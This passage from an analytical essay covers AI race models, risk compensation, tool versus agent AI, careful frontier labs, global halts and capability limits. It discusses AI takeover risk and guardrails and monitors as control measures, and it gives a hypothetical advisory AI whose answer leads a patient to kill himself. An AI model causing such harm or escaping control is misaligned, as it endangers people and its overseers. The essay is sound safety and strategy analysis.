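Less enmity and a wider range of skill always lower the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but by less each time. A lone team has no reason to skimp on safety, so its risk is zero. With the range of skill (µ) and enmity (e) both at 1 and no information about skill, a second team raises the risk to 50%, a third to 67% and a fourth to 75%. This supports the LessWrong commenter's argument that one more project adds less danger when there are already many.

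There is an exception when teams know only their own capability. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five. Only low-capability teams skimp on safety in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a low-capability team is to win.

The model leaves out the failure that worried Karnofsky, in which a team takes every precaution and still gets the AI's goals wrong. To add this failure, suppose that even complete care succeeds only 10% of the time. All the payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. A lone team then succeeds 10% of the time, and two racing teams succeed 5% of the time. The race still halves the chance of a good outcome, but it now lowers it by five percentage points instead of fifty.

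### What a careful newcomer does

Every team in the model races if it expects to gain by racing. The critics' argument is about a team that sincerely tries to be careful, and the model's assumptions are enough to work out what difference such a team would make. Suppose the team always takes full precautions, its rivals know this, µ and e are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

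| Teams already in the race | Who joins | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A team that races | 0% | 50% |
| One | A fully careful team | 0% | 12% |
| Two | A team that races | 50% | 67% |
| Two | A fully careful team | 50% | 50% |

Even a perfectly careful newcomer can do harm by giving a lone developer a rival. The developer could be completely safe when it had no competition, but now it cuts its safety level to about 0.82 to compete. It wins the race two times in three, and 18% of its wins end in disaster.

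When two teams are already racing, a careful newcomer makes almost no difference. It wins only about 4% of the time because its precautions set it back a full point. The racing teams respond to the newcomer by cutting their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the newcomer's occasional wins.

A reckless developer already in the race can reduce the risk far more by becoming careful than a careful newcomer can by joining. If one of two racing teams becomes fully careful, the risk falls from 50% to 12%, because the careful team wins a third of the time and its rival can be more careful too. The exact figures depend on the assumption that every team has the same range of skill. A careful team with much better researchers would win more often.

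### Whether rivals should know how close they are

In the model, the world is safest when no team knows anyone's capability. When everyone knows, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second most capable. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. If the top two teams are almost equally capable, the leader takes almost no precautions.

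This suggests that a careful team should hide how well it is doing, but the advice depends on how the race works. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that when capabilities are revealed, competitors may discover that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and have less to compete over. According to the same researchers' earlier paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

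In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This assumption fits Yudkowsky's picture, in which the first superintelligence determines everything that follows. It fits a market less well, because a company with a slightly worse chatbot still has customers.

### When better safety goes into speed

If a careful team gives its rivals safer methods, risk compensation can undo some of the benefit, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a discovery halves the chance of disaster at every level of performance. If developers respond by building systems whose extra performance doubles that chance, the world faces the same risk as before and gets more powerful AI sooner.

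Trager, Bova and colleagues built a tool for exploring this problem, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). Modeling Cooperation, which helped build it, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel out the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, even if every company knows how to apply it.

Making safety easier to achieve can even raise the total risk, but only if the improvement works at all levels of performance, including the most advanced, and the way performance determines the winner takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice.

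If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, improvements in safety always reduce the risk, because the companies cannot respond by increasing performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. Companies that care somewhat hold back some performance, and a small improvement in safety may persuade them to build more powerful systems. They start to become safer only when safety is easy enough to achieve that they reach the limit of what they can build. Research that also makes more powerful systems possible would bring back some of the problem.

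Seat belts and bicycle helmets raise the same worry, that people who feel safer will take more risks, but the added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. Unlike drivers, AI companies can lose a market by coming second, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Competition doesn't have to make companies reckless, though. Drug companies also compete hard, but regulators won't let them sell a drug without testing it, and patients can sue.

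*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the best numerical illustration for AI, using a model of three competing labs. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain, so safety research was still far from harmful in the model.

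Cheaper computing power is more dangerous than cheaper safety, because developers can spend it on either safety or performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a developer's performance p and its odds of avoiding disaster s as

p = B(X_p)^β and s = A(X_s)^α p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power it spends on each. The exponents α and β measure how quickly spending improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When identical developers compete, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if

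θ > α/β

If α and β are each 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, a 10% chance of disaster falls to about 8.5% when θ is 0.5 and rises to about 11.7% when θ is 1.5.

Jensen and colleagues also considered giving one developer cheaper computing power, which is close to the choice facing someone who wants to fund a careful lab. They counted a developer as careful if it believed safety was hard to achieve. When only the winner could cause a disaster, helping a much more careful developer was better than helping its rival, but helping one that was only somewhat more careful often made the world less safe. If careful developers are instead those that think a disaster would be worse for them, it is often better to help the less careful one, because the more careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

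A large enough subsidy makes almost any developer safe, because the developer can then win without hurrying. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof, and they apply to developers who want to win. Jensen and colleagues note that someone who cares only about safety would behave differently. But a careful lab that needs the best AI system to raise money also has a reason to win, like the developers in the model.

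### Why companies race when they expect to lose by it

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI when the market is below a certain size, but in larger markets they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

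Dziuda explained why a company would join the race in a 2026 article published by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it joined, so it might as well join and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A company without rivals expects 8 from success and −20 from catastrophe, a total of −12, so it prefers not to build. If a rival is certain to build, staying out gives the company −20. Joining adds half the expected winnings, or 4, for a total of −16, so it joins.

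This calculation assumes that the company's entry doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If it does, the company still gains by joining as long as the chance of catastrophe stays below about 24%. Other people have no share in the prize, so they lose from any increase in that chance. The company can therefore gain by joining even when its entry makes the world worse off.

In this model, adding competitors that behave like the existing ones makes matters worse. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. It might provide a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to slow down. The model therefore supports the critics' argument against starting another ordinary company, but it gives a careful newcomer a better chance of helping than the calculation from *Racing to the Precipice* does.

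In Gan's model of a race between labs, a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them, and the danger falls as the labs learn more about safety over time. But with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because it owns only a third of what a catastrophe would destroy. Each also expects a better chance of winning the market if it arrives early. So a lab accepts a month's delay only if this cuts the total hazard, the sum of each month's hazard, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule chosen for the labs jointly, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

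Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In it, three labs take 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. If a common rule limited all three, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. With two racing labs the chance would be 53%, and with four or five it would be 81%. These figures are illustrations and depend heavily on the starting scenario. If the chance with three racing labs were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

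Restraint by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is still a large benefit, and it comes mostly from having one fewer lab racing.

Rivals don't always respond to restraint by slowing down. Let Π be the value of winning the market and B the value that each lab keeps if it survives. For small changes, Gan finds that the others slow down only when

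Π/B > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is true for any prize. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than fifteen times. In a crowded field with a moderate prize, a lab that slows down a little makes the others speed up.

Competition can also delay the deployment of AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to deploy it when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A new developer's entry would then hurry rivals less than most race models suggest, since some would be willing to let the newcomer take the first risks.

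### When rivals stop if you stop

So far, this report has mostly treated a rival's decision to build as fixed. But a company may be building only because it expects others to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that advance until they decide to stop for good. Going further raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both companies. They quote Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so."

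If each company can see at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where a company level with its rival would no longer gain from going further while the rival stands still. Neither stops before the point where a company with no serious rival would. Suppose the danger grows by 0.1 percentage points each month, reaching 1% a month in the tenth month and 3% in the thirtieth. If a company far ahead would gain 1% in profit from its tenth month of progress, it stops there, because the danger then equals the gain. If a company level with its rival would still gain 3% from the thirtieth month, the race may go on until then.

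If one company's progress doesn't increase the percentage gain another gets from its own, these two points are the same, and the second company carries AI no further than a single company would. This is the most favorable result for a newcomer in any of these models, and it depends on everyone seeing immediately when somebody stops.

The result no longer holds if a company's rival is too slow to notice that it has stopped, because the company that stops first may fall behind in the meantime. The two can then race until disaster is certain. This can also happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. Racing to disaster is the only outcome when the companies have little trust in each other, but with more trust it is also possible that both stop at once.

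*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which companies can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and AI becomes dangerous only when the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year when both move at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If the companies keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing forever is worth less to them than keeping pace if the effective hazard is above 5% a year.

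Restraint isn't guaranteed, because each company may still want to get ahead. Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and it is no longer stable when the hazard is high. In between, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason to worry less about risk compensation. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a company can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

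A newcomer's effect therefore depends on whether it changes what companies expect. A newcomer that joins openly and stops when others stop might do little harm, but one that works in secret, as the institute once planned to, gives everyone else a reason to doubt that a pause is real. It may have chosen secrecy to keep dangerous ideas away from careless rivals, but those rivals still can't tell whether it is pausing.

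### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payment. Each Unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

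The researchers set the highest possible setback risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants copied their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

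The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both people had last chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so people who fell behind chose it more often. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also disappeared, or perhaps reversed slightly, for people who had just chosen Unsafe.

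A newcomer that puts others behind might therefore make them less careful, as the critics fear. But the stronger finding is that people acted more safely after seeing an opponent play Safe, which favors a visibly careful newcomer. The experiment can't show how much either effect would matter in a real race. Every participant had exactly one opponent, so there was no comparison group without competition. The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an unfriendly AI would kill everyone else too.

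### Someone will build it anyway

The usual defense of a risky attempt, as in the reply to Karnofsky, is that somebody else will build the AI anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a recent post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument that the race leaves no choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, when the danger is high, a company wants to race only if its rival does. Each company may then be predicting that the other will build the AI anyway, and each one's preparations make the other's prediction more accurate.

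In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it into racing. An American project begun in the belief that China was sure to build superintelligence could then help to create the rival it was meant to beat. The estimate of background risk therefore has to be based on what China would do without the American project.

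Entering the race can also make an agreement between developers less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all developers agree not to build a superintelligence, and that otherwise rivals build one, with an 80% chance of failure. The risk of failure is then 72%. The careful team from the start of this section, with a 20% chance of winning and a 60% failure rate, would lower that risk to about 68% by entering. But if its entry also reduces the chance of an agreement from 10% to 5%, the risk returns to about 72%. A RAND model suggests that developers will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate, so even a small chance of coordination may be very valuable.

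The defense works if the rivals' pace is fixed and no agreement is possible. Then the team's entry can't make anyone hurry, and the team only has to be less likely to fail than the developers it might replace. Rivals' pace may be fixed because they ignore the newcomer, or because they are already going as fast as they can. Gan's model includes the second case, with four labs already spending all the computing power they can on making AI more capable, so a fifth can't push them any further. If new labs don't add separate dangers, the chance of catastrophe stays at 81%.

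## The alternatives to attempting and to doing nothing

A team can only enter the race or stay out if it wants to build the same kind of machine as its rivals, at about the same time, and no rules forbid it. People on both sides of the dispute have proposed changing one or more of these conditions.

According to the original argument, an attempt at Friendly AI will probably fail and the failure will be catastrophic, so the world is safer without the attempt. Each proposal accepts part of this argument but rejects one of its unstated assumptions.

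| Proposal | What it accepts | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI that only gives advice | An AI with goals of its own would probably end in disaster | A powerful AI has to have goals |
| Use imperfect safety measures | Complete success is unlikely | Anything less is worthless |
| Make people wiser or more intelligent first | People today would probably fail | Later people would do no better |
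| Build carefully at the frontier | A failure could kill everyone | The world is safer if careful people stay out |
| Halt development everywhere | Any attempt made soon would fail | Others will build it whatever anyone does |
| Agree on limits to capability | Nobody can yet control a superintelligence | Developers must either build one or stop now |

### An AI that advises but does not act

In 2012 Karnofsky used Google Maps to explain what he meant by a tool. The program scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look again. Tricking a driver into taking a particular road would not serve any goal the program has.

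Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, with its likely consequences and some other actions that would score well. He thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating the action from carrying it out. A sufficiently intelligent tool might help people solve the problem of Friendliness, and would let them examine a proposed set of goals before giving it to an agent.

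Yudkowsky replied the following month that this sounds safe only when described in English. A tool has to choose what to tell people, and the rule it uses to choose can go wrong like any other goal. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him he will certainly die soon, and he ends his life in despair. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. People also can't check much of the advice that would make such a tool valuable, like a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer.

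He said only that a tool wasn't obviously the right choice, and that building one safely would take much the same experts as building a Friendly AI. This is a good defense of the institute's research, but a less convincing reason to think a tool would be just as dangerous, because a person who has to approve each action can at least refuse the ones that look wrong.

The most important objection in practice was that people want software that acts. Karnofsky expected powerful AI to run as a tool because most software did. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval. In the comments under Karnofsky's critique, a systems administrator said that he writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from long experience and many errors how to keep such programs from making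 a mess, but they still surprised him.

Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's theory of Friendliness, since using it would slow them down. He thought the remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. His point about the theory is fair, but it means tool AI protects the world only if somebody stops everyone else from building agents.

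By 2016 Karnofsky had become less confident in the tool approach, though he still thought it had potential. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also counted on tools being transparent, but deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He had once supposed that AI experts had a good reason to ignore the institute, probably the difference between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he now believed no established field had the relevant expertise.

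The first popular chatbots looked more like Karnofsky's tools than like anything Yudkowsky had described, since they answered a question and then did nothing until the next one. Companies then connected the same kind of model to browsers, code and other software and trained it to finish tasks, and these agents are now standard products. The systems administrator's account of how tools turn into agents has held up better than Karnofsky's forecast.

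Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a modern successor to this idea, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and could also act as a guardrail on other people's AI agents. Bengio founded a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to build it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two design choices. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Its training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. If an AI predicted that a bank would fail, for example, customers could panic and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. Training that counted this as a success would teach the AI to make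 self-fulfilling predictions. One of Karnofsky's commenters had raised this danger in 2012.

LawZero's researchers argue mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. People still have to check that a real system meets those conditions. When the system needs to search or use software, separate code does this and a guardrail withholds answers it rates as too risky, so much of the safety then depends on the guardrail.

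Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Anthropic's deals for computing power total $500 billion, more than two thousand times as much. LawZero may show that a powerful AI doesn't need goals, but it can't stop companies from building agents.

### A good chance of partial safety

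Another way to aim lower is to accept safety measures that might not work. A 2013 argument compares a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety with a 10% chance of achieving full safety. If 40% safety means a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, the first option gives a 16% chance of a good outcome and the second gives 10%, though the comparison depends on several assumptions.

| Situation | Aim for partial safety | Aim for full safety |
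|---|---|---|
| One AI, and disaster is certain if the work fails | 16% | 10% |
| Two AIs, each of which has to turn out safe | 6.4% | 10% |
| One AI, and a 30% chance of a good outcome if the work fails | 34% | 37% |

The second row assumes that a safety measure works or fails independently for each of the two AIs. A measure that works 40% of the time protects the world from both only 16% of the time, while a complete solution works for any number of AIs. Partial safety therefore makes most sense for a single dangerous transition, or as a way to gain time until somebody finds something better.

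In the last row, a failed research program leaves the world with the chance it would have had without the program. Full safety is the better option once that chance is above 20%. The 2013 argument therefore best suits people who think disaster is very likely without the work, as the institute did. The comparison also treats the two kinds of research as mutually exclusive. If people could pursue both without reducing either one's chance of success, and the chances were independent, the total in the first row would be about 24%.

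Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could guarantee only partial safety. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said that anyone who could really guarantee a 90% chance of success for a superintelligence could probably raise it to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. He didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even 90%. After a thousand successful trials, he would trust the next one if it took place under the same conditions, but a system that passes 10,000 simulations faces different conditions when it acts in the real world.

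Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who took part in the conversation, saw safety more as a matter of degree. He argued that the more technical work people do, the later in an AI's development they can add the results. Current practice is closer to his view, since companies add monitors, audits and extra training to models they did not design to be provably safe. But nobody knows whether these measures would give 40% safety, or any at all, against a system much more intelligent than the people using them.

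A partial safety measure may also lead a developer to launch an AI it would otherwise have held back. Suppose that without the measure, a team would abandon its project, and the chance of disaster from rivals would be 50%. If the measure gives the team's AI a 40% chance of being safe, launching it raises the chance of disaster to 60%. But if the team would have launched anyway, with disaster certain, the same measure lowers the chance from 100% to 60%.

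### Better people before better machines

Wei Dai preferred to improve the people who would eventually have to make these decisions. When a defender of the institute asked him in 2013 whether he had a concrete alternative, he listed making humans more intelligent, research on strategy, advocacy about the dangers of AI, and philosophical research he thought would not bring powerful AI closer. Most ambitiously, he wanted a government to use large-scale intelligence enhancement to gain a technological lead that nobody else could overcome.

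More intelligent people might find errors that nobody can see today, or recognize sooner that they can't build the AI safely. Dai therefore takes the critics' low opinion of present-day teams seriously without concluding that nobody should ever try. But more intelligent people could also build an unfriendly AI sooner, which may be why his plan combines enhancement with philosophy and a secure lead.

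The main objection is the time it would take. If parents could choose embryos for higher intelligence next year, the children would need about 25 years to become researchers. Suppose that a careful team could finish an AI now, with a 10% chance of success, and that each year of waiting carries a 5% chance that somebody else causes a disaster. The world then has a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. Waiting is worthwhile if the later team's chance of success is above 36%, because

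0.36 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

If the yearly risk is above about 9%, waiting for a later team would not be worth it, even if that team were certain to succeed. A drug or device that worked on adults would help much sooner, but nobody has one that makes people dramatically more intelligent.

In 2013 many people could still imagine having several decades to prepare. Today Dai's plan mostly makes sense during a halt in AI development, and Yudkowsky and Soares also favor enhancing human intelligence as a way out of a halt. Dai's preference for philosophy and strategy research is easier to act on, since people can do that work now at little risk, but they may not finish before companies build the AI.

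### A careful company at the frontier

OpenAI's founders assumed that somebody would build powerful AI anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When they and others announced OpenAI that December, they called it a nonprofit that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

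In 2011, Dario Amodei feared that people trying to prevent an AI disaster might cause one. He later led research at OpenAI, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It has also argued that researchers need the most capable models to study dangers that weaker ones don't pose.

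OpenAI was supposed to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each may be more careful than the company it set out to improve on, but each also gave existing developers another competitor. Judging by the race models, the added competition can cancel much of the benefit.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that there is now plenty of concrete safety work, so people with almost any skill can help. This partly answers his 2012 complaint about the lack of feedback. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would join the company that November to help design the character of its model, Claude.

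In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei offered evidence that Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's examples include the company's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, and for chip export controls. Anthropic also delayed the release of its model Mythos, filtered biological information very aggressively, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

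Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic includes its $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy spending to speed up AI research. Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic has also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei considers the spending and the AI-led research ordinary for a company in its position. They probably are, but if so, Anthropic's concern for safety hasn't made it slower than its rivals in these respects.

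The most important item on Calvin's list is a change to Anthropic's safety policy. The third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In 2013 Shulman had defended the idea of a careful team on the grounds that its members could stop. Anthropic can still stop without having promised to, and its delay of Mythos shows that it will sometimes hold a model back. But outsiders now have less reason to expect it to stop when that would let a rival take the lead.

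METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

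That redaction may have been responsible, but it prevented outsiders from checking the most important evidence. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Christiano reacted to the report by warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", though Mowshowitz himself thought people had changed their forecasts too much. He also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did poorly on safety research tasks. If this is typical, AI is shortening the time available for safety work without speeding up that work to the same degree, as Dai feared in 2013.

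METR's estimate shows that Anthropic, a company founded out of concern for safety, is helping to produce the acceleration that makes safety harder. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has made the world less safe, because its rivals might be accelerating just as quickly, and might have done so without Anthropic.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Bengio urged concerned staff to leave. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must build advanced AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals, because none of them is ready to build it safely.

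Bengio also admitted that he had ignored warnings about his own work for years so that he could keep doing it. People at AI companies now have even more reason to ignore such warnings. In an interview with Bengio, CBS News noted that Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires. Bengio has an interest too, since his organization, LawZero, is hiring.

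People can leave an AI company and still work on safety, as Benton (2026) did. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he describes colleagues who felt trapped. They thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton moved to METR because he thought the public would not demand restraint while only the companies could see the most advanced AI.

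The best-known reply to such calls comes from Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") and argued against it. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. In Plan C, careful companies get ahead of the others, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. If they stop on their own and no global pause follows, they lose the chance to carry out Plan C.

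Suppose a global pause has a 5% chance and would prevent disaster, and that Plan C succeeds 30% of the time with careful companies in the race and 20% of the time without them. If those companies stay in, the total chance of avoiding disaster is about 34%. If they stop on their own, they have to raise the chance of a pause from 5% to about 17% to do as well. But if their presence raises Plan C's chance only from 20% to 21%, the chance of a pause has to rise only to a little over 6%, so the dispute depends mostly on how much safer the careful companies are.

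Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is functionally the same as a more openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who think they are the good guys build a dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of the bad guys. Alexander's reasoning could still be right for one particular company, but every company in the race can use it, so outsiders learn very little from knowing that a company believes it.

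Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that stopping need not be permanent. A leading company could stop its capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers. If such a pause raised the risk of disaster by two percentage points when nobody followed and cut it by 30 points when others did, it would lower the risk on average as long as the chance of others following was above about 6%.

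Irving also thinks it may be harder to get companies to promise a conditional pause than to get them to pause. To keep the promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses by itself can define the pause to suit its own teams and strengthen the definition later.

### A halt for everyone

Yudkowsky once wanted the institute to build Friendly AI itself. In the 2013 conversation, he said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and summed up the mission as "just go do it". He had little hope that the institute could go to another project decades later, when disaster was close, with results that would make its AI safe. He thought a safe design could include parts from ordinary machine learning, but he was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a system already built without it.

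Muehlhauser guessed in the same conversation that the quickest route to a general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow programs. Companies have largely taken that route. On Yudkowsky's view, they built a kind of system that nobody could make Friendly afterwards, and MIRI was far from finishing an alternative. At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.

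In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train modern AI without designing its goals, so it will end up with goals nobody chose. They therefore want governments to make building a superintelligence illegal everywhere. Their proposal would put AI chips under international supervision, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and ban research that would make it possible to build powerful AI with fewer chips.

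Yudkowsky and Soares expect every team to fail, including their own, so they reject only the assumption that others will go ahead whatever anyone does. If a halt works, the risk from other developers falls close to zero, which makes almost any attempt worse than none.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. One commenter under Karnofsky's critique imagined a student in 2080 who could buy enough computing power for $200 to build a dangerous agent, and asked whether anyone would be comfortable relying on a gentleman's agreement then. The problem could arrive much sooner. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, then in ten years a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips, but limits on research would be harder to enforce because ideas are far easier to hide than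 data centers.

A halt that careful companies obey and others evade could also make matters worse. Suppose the chance of disaster is 70% with the careful companies in the race and 85% if only secret projects remain. The halt then reduces the risk only if it has more than about an 18% chance of stopping everybody. Enforcing the halt might also be dangerous, since attacking another country's data center could start a war.

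One argument for a halt is that it would be easier to enforce now than after another decade of progress, because large data centers need enormous amounts of power and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Even an imperfect halt might provide the years that Dai's plan needs. But Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the proposal collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

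Few governments seem close to agreeing to a pause. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", while the European Commission's president invited the largest companies to talks on pacing their work. A pause that includes everyone has more support within the companies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), protesters planned to gather outside the companies' offices in March to ask each company to pause if all the others did. Hassabis had already agreed informally to something like this, and Anthropic had expressed interest without committing.

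A company can sincerely support regulation and still propose rules that would make it very hard for anyone to stop it, as a draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress suggests. As Wiblin describes the draft in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the government could halt the training of a model only by convincing a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin was unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to obtain an order.

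### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a less drastic measure than a halt, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and change those limits over time, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build a superintelligence than surrender human control.

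They accept that a superintelligence might be impossible to control, but they reject the choice between building one and giving up. Their proposal would also provide some of the feedback that Karnofsky found lacking in 2012, because people could study each level of AI before going further. New faults might still appear only above the next limit.

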